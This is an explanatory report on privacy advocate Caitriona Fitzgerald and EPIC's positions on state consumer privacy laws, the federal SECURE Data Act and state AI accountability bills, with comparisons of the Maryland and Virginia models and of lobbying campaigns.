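# Caitriona Fitzgerald and EPIC on state privacy and AI legislation

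## Who Caitriona Fitzgerald is and the laws she works on

Caitriona Fitzgerald, a lawyer and privacy advocate, is deputy director and policy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. She works on laws that limit what companies may do with personal data and laws about automated systems that use it to make decisions about people. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most of these laws come from state legislatures. In June 2026 she testified in Congress against a bill that would replace many of them.

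Fitzgerald has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the State University of New York at Geneseo and a law degree from Northeastern University. According to her EPIC staff biography, *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, she began her career in the Massachusetts legislature. She was legal counsel to the joint committee on telecommunications, utilities and energy, and chief of staff to State Senator Barry Finegold, for whom she worked mainly on election law. She clerked at EPIC in 2007 and joined full-time in 2015. She now leads the development of its policy agenda and has testified before Congress and dozens of state legislatures.

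Caitriona Fitzgerald wrote *Grading on a Curve*, according to her contributor biography (Tech Policy Press' *Caitriona Fitzgerald*). The report ranked the privacy bills then before Congress. Senator Ed Markey's Privacy Bill of Rights ranked first when EPIC (2019) originally released the report. The April update, EPIC's *Grading on a Curve* (2020), gave the top rank to the Online Privacy Act, a House bill that would have created a federal data protection agency. The report lists ten elements of a good privacy law, including limits on data collection, algorithmic transparency, a right for individuals to sue, an independent agency and no override of stronger state laws. Six years later, Fitzgerald's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* kept the core of that list but no longer called for a new agency.

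EPIC, founded in 1994, uses research, lawsuits and lobbying to protect privacy. In its annual report for 2024, EPIC (2025) states that it takes no money from corporations or government agencies. But courts sometimes send unclaimed money from class-action settlements to a nonprofit whose work relates to the case, and EPIC's *Cy Pres Awards* lists such payments from settlements with Facebook and Google. Some of its income therefore comes from companies it criticizes, though as court-approved payments rather than gifts. It also receives foundation grants. EPIC is small, with annual revenue of about $3 million according to Granted AI's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a profile that draws on tax filings.

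With that budget, EPIC tries to shape bills mostly by supplying expertise. Its staff testify, sign coalition letters for and against particular bills, advise individual legislators, and write model bills. *A New Model for State Privacy Legislation* (Fitzgerald and Schwartz, 2025) presents a model bill that EPIC drafted with Consumer Reports, the consumer organization where Matt Schwartz works. The two organizations based it on Connecticut's existing law because state lawmakers had told them they would rather strengthen a familiar text than start over.

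EPIC also grades state privacy laws. In a January 2025 scorecard with the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, it graded 19 of them and gave eight an F and none an A. The grades are useful for comparing statutes, but they measure how closely each law matches what EPIC wants, because EPIC picks the criteria. They don't measure what happened to anyone's data.

The scorecard results come from *Statement of Alan Butler* (Butler, 2025), which EPIC's executive director delivered to a Senate subcommittee. He and Fitzgerald make much the same case on privacy, often in similar words, but they are separate witnesses. Kara Williams, whom EPIC lists as counsel, gave much of its testimony on AI bills. Fitzgerald directs the policy work that includes these statements, but that is no reason to attribute her colleagues' words to her.

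### How a state privacy law works

Twenty-four states now have a general consumer privacy law. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, counted 20 at the start of the year and added Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also reported in November that four states had enacted laws this year. Fitzgerald gave the total as 22 in her June testimony. The difference is probably Vermont and Florida. Vermont's governor signed its law on June 16, after she testified. Some tallies exclude Florida because its law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026).

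Most of these laws share a design, and Kentucky's is typical. In *Framework debate shows as Kentucky nears comprehensive privacy law*, Duball (2024) described its terms shortly before it passed. It covers businesses that handle the data of more than 100,000 consumers, or that earn half their revenue from selling the data of more than 25,000. Residents can tell these businesses to stop selling their data or using it for targeted advertising. As in other states with these laws, they can also ask to see, correct or delete their data. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

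Most states are stricter about sensitive data, such as health, biometric or precise location data, and require companies to get permission first. The laws also have large gaps in coverage. Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that all of them exempt data that federal statutes already cover, such as medical records under the health privacy law HIPAA, and that most aim to spare small businesses.

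A few terms are central to the dispute over these laws. One is "notice and choice," an approach that lets a company use data for any purpose it discloses. A person who objects must opt out or go without the service. Fitzgerald gave the House subcommittee the example of her eight-year-old's soccer leagues. Each league he joins makes her download an app to see the schedule, and the app has no "disagree" button.

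Fitzgerald instead wants data minimization, a rule limiting the personal data a company may collect and use. In EPIC's strong form, the company may collect and use only what it needs to provide the product or service the person asked for. Butler gives the example of a map app. Someone who wants directions expects the app to use their location for that, but does not expect it to pass the location to other companies that build profiles. Industry-backed laws also contain clauses headed "data minimization," but these tie the limit to whatever purposes the company has disclosed.

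A private right of action lets a person sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a government enforcer. A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation after being notified of it and so avoid a penalty. Kentucky gives companies 30 days, and its right to cure never expires. In several other states, the right expires a year or two after the law took effect, or the enforcer decides whether to grant it.

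Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal law that sets a floor lets states pass stronger protections. The Video Privacy Protection Act, which protects records of what people rent or watch, works this way. A federal law that sets a ceiling forbids stronger state protections. Fitzgerald's main objection to the SECURE Data Act, the federal bill before the House subcommittee, is that it would set a low ceiling.

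### Two families of law

California passed the first of the state privacy laws in 2018, under pressure from a citizens' ballot initiative, but few states copied it, and the text that spread came from Washington State. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) traced that text's history in *Laboratories of Capture*, written for Issue One, a political reform group. Washington's 2019 bill started from the European Union's data protection regulation, and companies then worked to add exemptions and narrow the rights. Microsoft's president called legislators, one of its policy directors marked up the draft, and the company's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to more than $1 million in 2019. Lawmakers left out the private right of action that the attorney general's office had asked for, and the bill failed in April 2019.

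Virginia enacted a closely related law two years later. Reuters reporters Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra, working from confidential Amazon documents, found that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and had raised its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. In a reply included in Business Insider's *Former Biden aide helped Amazon kill off dozens of privacy laws nationwide*, an Amazon spokesperson called the investigation's premise "flawed" and objected that the reporters had relied on early, incomplete drafts.

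In addition to the Reuters report, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* cites an earlier report by the news site Protocol that Amazon wrote the original bill with input from Microsoft. Amazon may have written less of it than "drafted" suggests. While the bill was pending, the Consumer Federation of America (2021) called it nearly identical to the Washington bill, so Amazon probably contributed largely by taking an existing text across the country and finding it a sponsor.

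The second family began in Congress, where the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. The bill combined strong data minimization with a compromise on lawsuits that would have let individuals seek court orders and compensation for actual losses. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. In 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Neither bill became law, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to disagreements over enforcement, preemption and the scope of individual rights, intensified by industry lobbying.

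EPIC supported both bills, although *Grading on a Curve* had made respect for stronger state laws one of its ten elements. Fitzgerald says EPIC disliked the preemption clauses but judged the protections largely stronger than anything the states then had. Not everyone on her side agreed. Ashkan Soltani, then head of California's privacy agency, called ADPPA "a trap" and told The Markup that it would lock in a weaker standard and stop states from improving on it as technology changed. His objection is fair. EPIC's position on preemption has always depended on what Congress offers in return, and Fitzgerald opposes the 2026 bill because, in her view, it offers less protection than state law already does.

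After ADPPA failed, Maryland's legislature used its language in 2024 for the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which limits data collection to what the requested product or service needs and bans the sale of sensitive data. The same year, Vermont's legislature passed a bill that went further and included a private right of action, but the governor vetoed it.

Maryland's law and the rival model share a framework of definitions and consumer rights, and differ in a few clauses on data minimization, sensitive data and enforcement. The Maryland law's sponsor, Sara Love, started from Delaware's statute, which follows the rival model, and rewrote selected provisions. EPIC wrote its own model bill the same way, starting from Connecticut's statute.

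States also move from one family toward the other. In September 2026, Delaware barred companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested. The advertising industry opposed the law, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). But California's governor vetoed a ban on such sales that month, calling a categorical ban "a step too far," according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

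### Why so many states copied Virginia

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act say it follows a model that both Republican and Democratic states have adopted. Fitzgerald responds that those adoptions reflect the lobbying power of large technology companies and are little evidence that the laws protect anyone. She says the companies funded coalitions, trade groups and groups posing as grassroots campaigns, and recruited local business organizations, to push the Virginia text in state after state. She says the tactic has succeeded in "over twenty states." That figure is correct only if it counts every state with a law except California, including Maryland, whose statute she praises.

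Her witness is Whitney Westerfield, a Republican who was then a state senator in Kentucky. At a Vermont hearing in April 2024, he described "a lot of people demanding that my bill not advance." He named the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, AT&T and Amazon, and said the Chamber took its information from members of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group. *In the Trenches with State Policymakers Working to Pass Data Privacy Laws* (Lennett, 2024) contains the longer transcript. In it, Westerfield says that his bill passed the Senate in 2023 with two votes against and that one member of the Senate leadership held it back the next year. He says industry meanwhile found a House sponsor for a bill he called "Virginia more or less."

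Press coverage supports much of this. A March 2023 press report, reposted by NetChoice (2023), quotes a letter to Kentucky's senators rejecting any bill with a private right of action. NetChoice, a technology trade association, signed the letter, as did the State Privacy and Security Coalition, AT&T, Target and Walgreens. *Tech Lobbyists Don't Want States to Let You Sue Over Privacy Violations* (Dissent, 2023) excerpts a Bloomberg story reporting that lobbyists had answered Westerfield's 2022 bill with an alternative based on Virginia's law. Amazon belongs to the coalition, but its own role in Kentucky is less clear.

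The two Kentucky bills ended up more alike than Fitzgerald's account implies. Westerfield had originally based his on Virginia's text. Earlier versions required opt-in consent and allowed some private lawsuits, but by 2024 he had conceded enough that Consumer Reports withdrew its support. He told Duball that the rival bills were "nearly identical" apart from seven provisions he considered meaningful. The Senate then passed the House bill unanimously.

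Its sponsor, Representative Josh Branscum, said he copied Virginia so that the wording would match that of neighboring states. Industry groups also argue for uniform laws. In The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*, TechNet, another trade association, argues that differing laws confuse consumers and hurt the economy, and NetChoice argues that small firms cannot afford to comply with all of them. In *Chamber voices opposition to burdensome privacy bill in Senate hearing* (2023), the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce also objects to opt-in consent, arguing that it would interrupt everyone with repeated requests for the sake of those who mind.

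The argument against a patchwork of state laws has some merit. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who fought the same lobbyists and despises their methods, told the Vermont committee that the patchwork "does come with a cost" and described a nonprofit client with enormous compliance bills. Marjorie Smith, a Democratic legislator in New Hampshire, found the case for near-identical state laws compelling and said that lobbying had not weakened her state's bill.

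Outside groups on both sides help draft privacy bills. Maggie O'Neil, a Maine legislator, told the Vermont hearing that she had turned to Fitzgerald for guidance on her own bill, which she based on ADPPA, while industry lobbyists wrote the competing bill. The two sides differ in resources, and O'Neil said she had never seen so many lobbyists hired over a bill in eight years in office. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025), an advocacy paper that EPIC hosts, cites a count of 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing large technology companies and their associations in 31 states. These numbers indicate the scale of the lobbying, but not how many legislators would have voted differently without it. The lawmakers at the Vermont hearing were there because they had fought the industry, so their experience may not be typical.

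The best evidence that industry lobbyists wanted more than uniform state laws comes from Montana. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, chose Connecticut's law as his template. Industry representatives agreed to it, then tried to weaken it. Zolnikov later saw testimony from Maryland in which the same organizations asked legislators to adopt Connecticut's law as it stood.

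## What she asks a privacy law to do

A fuel-price app needs its users' location to show them the cheapest gas nearby, but its owner might also want to sell that data to car insurers, who would use it to judge how people drive. In a similar real case, the Texas attorney general sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025, alleging that they had collected location data through software hidden in apps such as GasBuddy and Life360. Fitzgerald cited the lawsuit that April in testimony to Massachusetts legislators (EPIC, 2025). A few clauses in a state's privacy law determine whether the fuel-price app's owner could legally sell the data, and Maryland and Virginia differ on most of them.

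### Maryland and Virginia compared

| Clause | Maryland | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide the product or service the person requested | Collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed |
| Sensitive data | Collect and use only what is "strictly necessary" for the requested product or service; never sell | Collect, use and sell with consent, though a later amendment bans some sales |
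| Minors | No targeted advertising to people under 18 and no sale of their data | As passed in 2021, a parent's consent for children under 13 |
| Discrimination | No use of data that denies people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of a protected trait | No use of data that breaks existing anti-discrimination law |
| Universal opt-out signals | Companies must honor them | No requirement |
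| Private right of action | None | None |

Under Virginia's rule for ordinary data, the owner of an app that helps people find cheap gas can collect almost anything if its privacy policy lists a purpose. Most state privacy laws use the same wording, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*. Maryland limits the owner to the data the app needs to help someone find cheap gas.

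Virginia and Maryland both treat precise location more strictly because it is sensitive data. Virginia's original text let the owner sell it if users consented. In Maryland, the owner may use location to find nearby gas stations but can't sell it to insurers, even if users consent. A driver who wants a discount for careful driving can probably still get one by asking an insurer for a policy that tracks them, because the tracking is then part of the product they requested.

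Virginia's law has since moved closer to Maryland's. Fitzgerald told Congress in June 2026 that Virginia, Oregon and Connecticut had banned the sale of some sensitive data. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) lists precise location among the subjects of recent state amendments, including Virginia's. If Virginia's ban covers location, as seems likely, the app's owner can no longer make the sale there either. Many of the states that copied Virginia's older rule still have a similar one.

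Maryland's rule for ordinary data limits what a company collects. EPIC wants the limit to also cover what the company uses and transfers. This matters when a company collects data for a good reason and later finds another use for it. Fitzgerald told the House subcommittee that these secondary uses often do the most harm.

A universal opt-out signal is a browser setting that lets people tell every website they visit not to sell their data or use it for targeted advertising, so they don't have to opt out one company at a time. Fitzgerald says twelve states, with a combined 80 million residents, require companies to honor it.

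Her main evidence for a private right of action comes from Illinois, whose 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue. Lawsuits under it led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its system to private companies. She contrasts Illinois with states where only the attorney general can sue and where, she says, there has been little enforcement or compliance.

In March 2025 testimony on S.71, a Vermont bill, Fitzgerald answered the common objection that strict data minimization would end online advertising (EPIC, 2025). The bill would have let companies match ads to the page a person is reading and use ordinary data to advertise to their own customers. A shop could also have shown people ads on other sites for sneakers they had viewed on its own, unless they opted out. The bill would have banned tracking people across many unrelated websites to build profiles of them.

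Her answer is convincing, but it shows that "necessary for the requested service" isn't a complete rule. People don't visit a shoe store's website in order to see its ads elsewhere, so the bill also needed a list of permitted uses. How a strict law works in practice would depend largely on that list. In Massachusetts, Andrew Kingman, a lawyer for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, argued that Maryland's untested rule could make it harder for companies to provide security patches, according to Privacy Daily's *Mass. Legislators Urge Privacy Action But Face Many Options at Hearing*. Legislators can address that objection by including security in the list, and most state privacy laws already have an exception for it.

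### The model bill and three state campaigns

The State Data Privacy Act, a model bill from EPIC and Consumer Reports, replaces the weakest clauses of Connecticut's law. Companies could collect and use data only when "reasonably necessary" to provide the requested service. They could use their own data for most advertising but could not, by default, track people across websites. The bill bans the sale of sensitive data and requires companies to honor universal opt-out signals. It includes a private right of action that exempts small businesses. Fitzgerald and Schwartz call the bill a compromise that falls short of either organization's ideal.

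Existing laws fell short of this model in EPIC's January 2025 scorecard. Eight, including Virginia's, got an F, and the other eleven got grades between B and D.

Fitzgerald testified for strong bills in three states in 2025, and none of those bills has become law in the form she supported.

In Vermont, S.71 originally included strict data minimization, a ban on selling sensitive data and a right for individuals to sue violators. By April 2026 its sponsors had dropped the right to sue. Fitzgerald still supported the bill but called the change a massive concession, according to EPIC (2026). The House then weakened the bill further and passed it 129 to 3, as VermontBiz's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71* (2026) reported. The final text limits data collection to disclosed purposes and allows the sale of sensitive data with consent. EPIC and Consumer Reports urged senators to reject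 it. Fitzgerald wrote that passing it was "actually worse than passing nothing at all" because it would give Vermonters an illusion of privacy, according to EPIC (2026). The governor signed it, and it takes effect in January 2028.

That judgment of the Vermont law is too harsh. The Future of Privacy Forum ranks the law among the broadest in the country. It covers companies that handle the data of as few as 35,000 consumers, and it bans selling data about 13- to 17-year-olds or using it for targeted advertising. EPIC also objected that the bill undermined Vermont's earlier law on children's online safety, but under the enacted text, the more protective law prevails where the two conflict. The legislature can also improve the law later, and it has already stated that it will consider a private right of action if the attorney general doesn't get enough money for enforcement.

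In Maine, Fitzgerald supported LD 1822, a bill closely modeled on Maryland's law. She opposed LD 1224 and LD 1088, which followed the industry model, and LD 1284, which would have repealed existing privacy protections (EPIC, 2025). LD 1822 passed both chambers in early 2026, and the Senate voted 18 to 14 for final enactment on April 6 (Maine State Senate, *Roll Call #895*, 2026). It then failed in the House by five votes (EPIC, *Maine Legislature Fails to Enact Maine Online Data Privacy Act*, 2026). The Maine State Chamber of Commerce had opposed it, and Governor Janet Mills had asked for a compromise with a bill that businesses supported. Maine still has no general privacy law of either kind.

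Massachusetts legislators had eight comprehensive privacy bills before them in April 2025. Fitzgerald supported four of them. H.78 followed the model that EPIC wrote with Consumer Reports, and S.45, S.29 and H.104 followed ADPPA, the 2022 federal bill. Industry groups preferred H.80, which resembled Connecticut's law. Massachusetts has not enacted any of the eight.

### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that have at least $25 million in revenue and handle the data of more than 200,000 people, and to those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data.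 These thresholds would leave out some companies that state laws now cover, as Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* notes.

At the June 3 hearing, Fitzgerald told members that the bill's data minimization section was really "data maximization" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Because a company breaks the rule only by failing to disclose a purpose, it has reason to list as many purposes as possible in the vaguest terms. She also said the section adds nothing, because consumer protection law already requires companies to be truthful in their privacy policies.

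Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces a nearly identical clause, supported her position. He called the clause an "exploitable standard" and asked his legislature to adopt Maryland's rule.

Her written testimony makes several other criticisms:

- **Consent:** Companies could sell sensitive data with consent, and they could ask for that consent in the same document as everything else. The bill has no ban on "dark patterns," designs that steer people toward a choice, such as a bright "accept" button beside a hidden "disagree."
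- **Teenagers:** Companies would need a parent's verified consent before processing any of a teenager's data. Fitzgerald expects this to bury parents in requests that they would learn to ignore. She would instead limit the data to what the service strictly needs, and ban its sale and its use for targeted advertising.
- **Opt-outs:** The bill would not require companies to honor universal opt-out signals. It would give the Commerce Department three years to report on whether the technology, which is already in wide use, is feasible.
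- **Assessments:** Nineteen of the 22 state laws she counted make companies assess the risks of some of their data processing. The bill does not.
- **Civil rights:** ADPPA and APRA would have banned discriminatory uses of data. Under this bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would refer discrimination complaints to other agencies.

At the hearing she also criticized an exemption for pseudonymous data, which includes the advertising IDs that companies use to follow people online. She said the exemption would make the right to opt out of tracking almost meaningless.

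At the hearing, Fitzgerald disagreed about consent with Tyler Bridegan, who led privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general until late 2025. Bridegan said that valid consent must be specific and informed, and that the company has to prove it obtained consent. His office insisted on a short, separate disclosure. Fitzgerald replied that many state laws contain such safeguards and this bill leaves them out. The bill does define consent as specific, informed and unambiguous, according to Bridegan's written testimony, so a court might still require what he described. But the fuel-price app's owner would have a better chance of defending a buried consent form under this bill than in a state that explicitly prohibits one.

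### Why she would rather have no federal law

Fitzgerald argued that passing the bill would be "worse than no federal data privacy law at all," mainly because it combines weak rules with a limit that stops states from going further. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, wording that the Supreme Court has called "deliberately expansive." She attached a list of state laws that might be overridden, including laws on robocalls, data breaches, civil rights and children's safety. She also warned that companies would use the clause to fight lawsuits like the one a Kentucky school district had just settled with Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok for $27 million.

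Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped write the bill, asked how that could be true when more than half the states had no general privacy law. Fitzgerald answered that most companies already let people in all 50 states see, correct and delete their data, so the bill would add very little. Her answer covers only part of the bill. Companies that offer these rights voluntarily can withdraw them. People in over half the states would also gain something right away because, as Bridegan pointed out, those states have no protections for sensitive data.

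Her stronger argument is that once Congress passes a law, it will consider privacy dealt with for decades, while the ceiling would stop states from responding to new technology. Even people in states with no law today would lose out, since Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma also had none at the start of 2026. This makes "worse than nothing" easier to defend for a federal law than in Vermont.

She weakened her case by overstating it. In her testimony, she calls the bill weaker than the weakest state law and, a few pages later, weaker than "nearly every one of them." The second claim is more plausible, since the bill requires consent to collect sensitive data, for example, and California's law does not.

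Her standard for preemption is also stricter than the one EPIC applied to ADPPA and APRA. She told Obernolte that a federal law with broad preemption takes rights away unless it exceeds the strongest state law. According to Quinlan, APRA would have overridden some stronger state protections, including Illinois's biometric law. EPIC still supported APRA because it judged the bill stronger overall.

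### Would a federal floor lead to fifty different laws?

Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, said that companies now have to track "50 moving goalposts." She said that 21 of the 22 state laws shared one structure, but that at least 30 amendments had begun to make them diverge. Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, cited estimates that differing laws cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. Such a large figure is hard to reconcile with Goodloe's evidence that nearly all the laws share a structure.

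Representative John Joyce, the bill's sponsor, accused consumer groups of changing their own standards. Consumer Reports had praised Connecticut's law as strong in 2022, but advocates were now attacking a federal bill based on the same model. He has a point, although the attorney general's complaint about Connecticut's law suggests that people also learned from seeing it in practice.

Fitzgerald answers the patchwork argument by saying Congress should set a floor. She named eight federal privacy laws, including those on video rentals, credit reports, bank records and electronic communications, and said all of them let states go further. Even so, she said, "there has not been a wave of state laws" on these subjects. If the federal standard is high enough, states have little reason to add to it.

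The record is more mixed than that. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, one of the eight laws she cites, bars stricter state laws on several subjects, so it can't show what happens when a federal law only sets a minimum. The federal law on electronic communications allows stricter state wiretap laws, and Representative Russ Fulcher said that law firms had filed more than 4,600 lawsuits under such laws over ordinary website tools such as cookies. Over 3,000 of them were in California. These suits mostly apply existing laws to new technology, so they don't refute her claim about new legislation, but the age of the law matters little to a business being sued. Her own list of state laws at risk also includes robocall laws, even though federal law already covers robocalls.

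Her eight examples are also narrow. Few legislators campaign on video rental records, whereas a general privacy law covers almost every business and many current political disputes, so states would probably add to a federal floor, particularly a low one. Her claim is more persuasive as an argument for a high floor than as a prediction that states would not add to it.

### Cure periods and lawsuits

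The SECURE Data Act would give companies 45 days to fix a violation before the FTC or a state could act. Fitzgerald argued that Allstate, for example, could stop selling the data within that period and avoid a penalty, although the insurers would already have it.

Bridegan, whose office brought that case, disagreed. Texas has a 30-day right to cure, but his office concluded that it didn't apply because nobody can undo collecting data without consent. In his view, the right covers mistakes such as missing language in a privacy policy. The lawsuit is good evidence for his reading, but another attorney general might be less aggressive and a court might disagree. Fitzgerald would rather copy the states where the right expires or the enforcer decides when to offer it. That would still protect companies that make honest mistakes, and would spare enforcers an argument over what counts as a cure.

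Watts and Bridegan prefer to leave enforcement to government rather than private lawsuits. They described small firms that pay $10,000 or $15,000 to settle weak claims because hiring a lawyer would cost more, and Bridegan noted that Texas had more than once recovered over $1 billion from a company. Fitzgerald replied that a state's privacy division may have only two or three lawyers, and that one case against a very large company could occupy them for five years. Government agencies also rarely act when a company ignores one person's request to delete their data.

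She proposed a compromise that would exempt small businesses and let people seek only court orders and compensation for actual losses, as ADPPA did. This would remove most of the incentive for the lawsuits that Watts described, but also some of the deterrence. The users of a fuel-price app might struggle to prove what the sale of their location had cost them. In her Vermont testimony, Fitzgerald therefore favored statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a person can recover without proving a loss.

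The bill has made little progress since the hearing. At the end of August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small." If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

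## What EPIC asks an AI law to do

EPIC wants AI laws to deal with two problems that a strong privacy law might not solve. Suppose an employer's software ranks a woman near the bottom of the applicants for a job, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and rejects her. A strong privacy law would limit the personal data the software could use, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone check whether the software ranks disabled people unfairly, and she might never learn that software had ranked her.

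*AI Legislation Scorecard*, published in June 2024, lists what EPIC thinks an AI law should contain. Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC, wrote it, and Fitzgerald was one of five colleagues who contributed. It is a checklist for judging any AI bill and, unlike EPIC's scorecard on privacy laws, gives no grades.

### From application to lawsuit

EPIC says an AI law should apply to any system that helps make a consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects someone's life, such as a decision about a job, a home, credit or health care. The law should apply even if the system is a simple scoring formula or its output is only one factor among several. An employer that used such a system would therefore be covered even if a person made the final decision to turn an applicant down.

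EPIC would then ban algorithmic discrimination, the use of an automated system that treats people worse, by intent or in effect, because of a protected trait such as race or disability. Some bills instead impose a duty of care, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. EPIC says a duty of care "alone is not sufficient." If the employer tested its software reasonably and the software still ranked disabled applicants lower, the employer would have met a duty of care but violated a ban.

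EPIC would ban some uses of AI whatever their results. For example, the employer could not film the applicant's interview and use software to read her emotions. EPIC would also ban social scoring, nonconsensual deepfakes, and facial recognition that searches for one face among many. Regulators would need a way to ban other uses that don't work as advertised or are more likely than not to cause harm.

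The testing duties fall on both the developer, which builds or modifies the system, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the employer). Before the employer could start using the software, the developer would have to give it test results proving that the software works for hiring and does not discriminate. Independent auditors would examine the system at least once a year and after any major change. The employer would have to send the results to the enforcer without waiting for a request, and publish a plain-language summary.

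If an assessment found signs of bias, the employer would have to stop using the software until it was fixed, or permanently if it couldn't be. EPIC adds that the pause must not disrupt essential services. Avoiding disruption is fairly easy for an employer whose recruiters can read the applications themselves, but harder for a benefits office that depends on its system.

The employer would have to tell the applicant about the software early enough for her to opt out and have a person judge her application, without hurting her chances. If it rejected her, it would have to explain how the software produced her ranking, in enough detail for her to spot a mistake such as a missing degree. She could then correct the mistake and ask a person to decide again. If the employer or the developer broke the law, she could sue for statutory damages.

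### The hardest demands to meet

EPIC would keep "unexplainable/uninterpretable" systems out of consequential decisions, but the scorecard defines neither word. Read strictly, the rule excludes most modern AI, because developers can't fully trace how a large neural network produces an output. EPIC may mean something less strict, since the explanation it wants for the applicant only has to let her tell whether the decision relied on wrong or incomplete information. An employer could often do that by listing the data and main factors behind her ranking. A legislature that copied the rule would have to choose between these readings.

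Developers would also have to delete the data they used to train a system when training is complete or within two years, whichever comes first. This would protect people from leaks and from new uses of their data, but it would interfere with the audits EPIC would require. If an auditor finds in the third year that the software marks down disabled applicants, the developer will want to look for the cause in the training data, which will already have been deleted. EPIC would make companies keep audit records for five years, but those are a poor substitute. An exception for secure copies that only auditors could use would solve much of the problem.

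The ban on discrimination may be harder still. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a test that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the job requires it. EPIC's definition covers discriminatory effects but includes no such defense. It also treats income level as a protected trait. Software that favors applicants with degrees will tend to favor richer ones, so the ban, read literally, could outlaw ordinary hiring criteria.

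### Bills in Connecticut, Maryland, New York and Congress

EPIC has supported bills that fall well short of the scorecard and asked for amendments. In February 2025, Williams testified in support of Connecticut's S.B. 2. EPIC (2025) asked for four changes: a ban on algorithmic discrimination in place of a duty of care, a private right of action, definitions that companies couldn't use to exempt themselves, and no exceptions to the right to appeal. The state Senate passed the bill that May, but the House never voted on it. A later Connecticut law requires employers to disclose whether layoffs involved AI (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

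Fitzgerald and Williams both signed the testimony on Maryland's H.B. 1331, in which EPIC (2025) proposed new wording clause by clause. Several of the changes would have helped the rejected applicant:

- **Coverage:** The bill applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision but didn't define the term. EPIC's definition included any output that a company used as even a partial basis for the decision.
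- **Explanation:** The bill let people correct wrong data but didn't clearly entitle them to learn what data the system had used. EPIC added a right to the main reasons for an adverse decision.
- **Appeals:** A company could refuse an appeal that it thought was against the person's "best interests." EPIC would have left that judgment to the person.
- **Liability:** Courts would have presumed that a company had met its duty to prevent discrimination if it had followed the bill's other rules. EPIC objected that those rules were mostly about documentation, and that the attorney general would have to spend more to win each case.

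The bill gave developers 90 days after changing a system to update its documentation. EPIC wanted the update to come first, but its proposed amendment required it "not later than 90 days before" any change. That wording would have made a developer that discovered bias in its software wait three months to fix it.

Maryland's other bill, S.B. 936, started from a Virginia bill that EPIC considered full of loopholes. EPIC (2025) supported S.B. 936 with amendments from its sponsor, Senator Katie Fry Hester, to strengthen it, and welcomed its limited private right of action. Neither Maryland bill became law that session.

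The New York AI Act comes closer to meeting the scorecard's criteria. According to EPIC (2026), it would ban algorithmic discrimination, require regular independent audits, and allow people to opt out or appeal, and to sue. In Congress, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in September 2025. It would make companies assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions. EPIC (2025) has backed the bill since its first version in 2019. Neither bill appears to have passed.

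### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado passed the first broad state law of this kind in 2024. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it mandated risk management programs and impact assessments, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025). Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" about its effect on innovation, and other leading Democrats pressed for a delay, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). During a special session in August 2025, EPIC (2025) urged legislators to keep the act's protections. They did, but they postponed the start date to June 2026.

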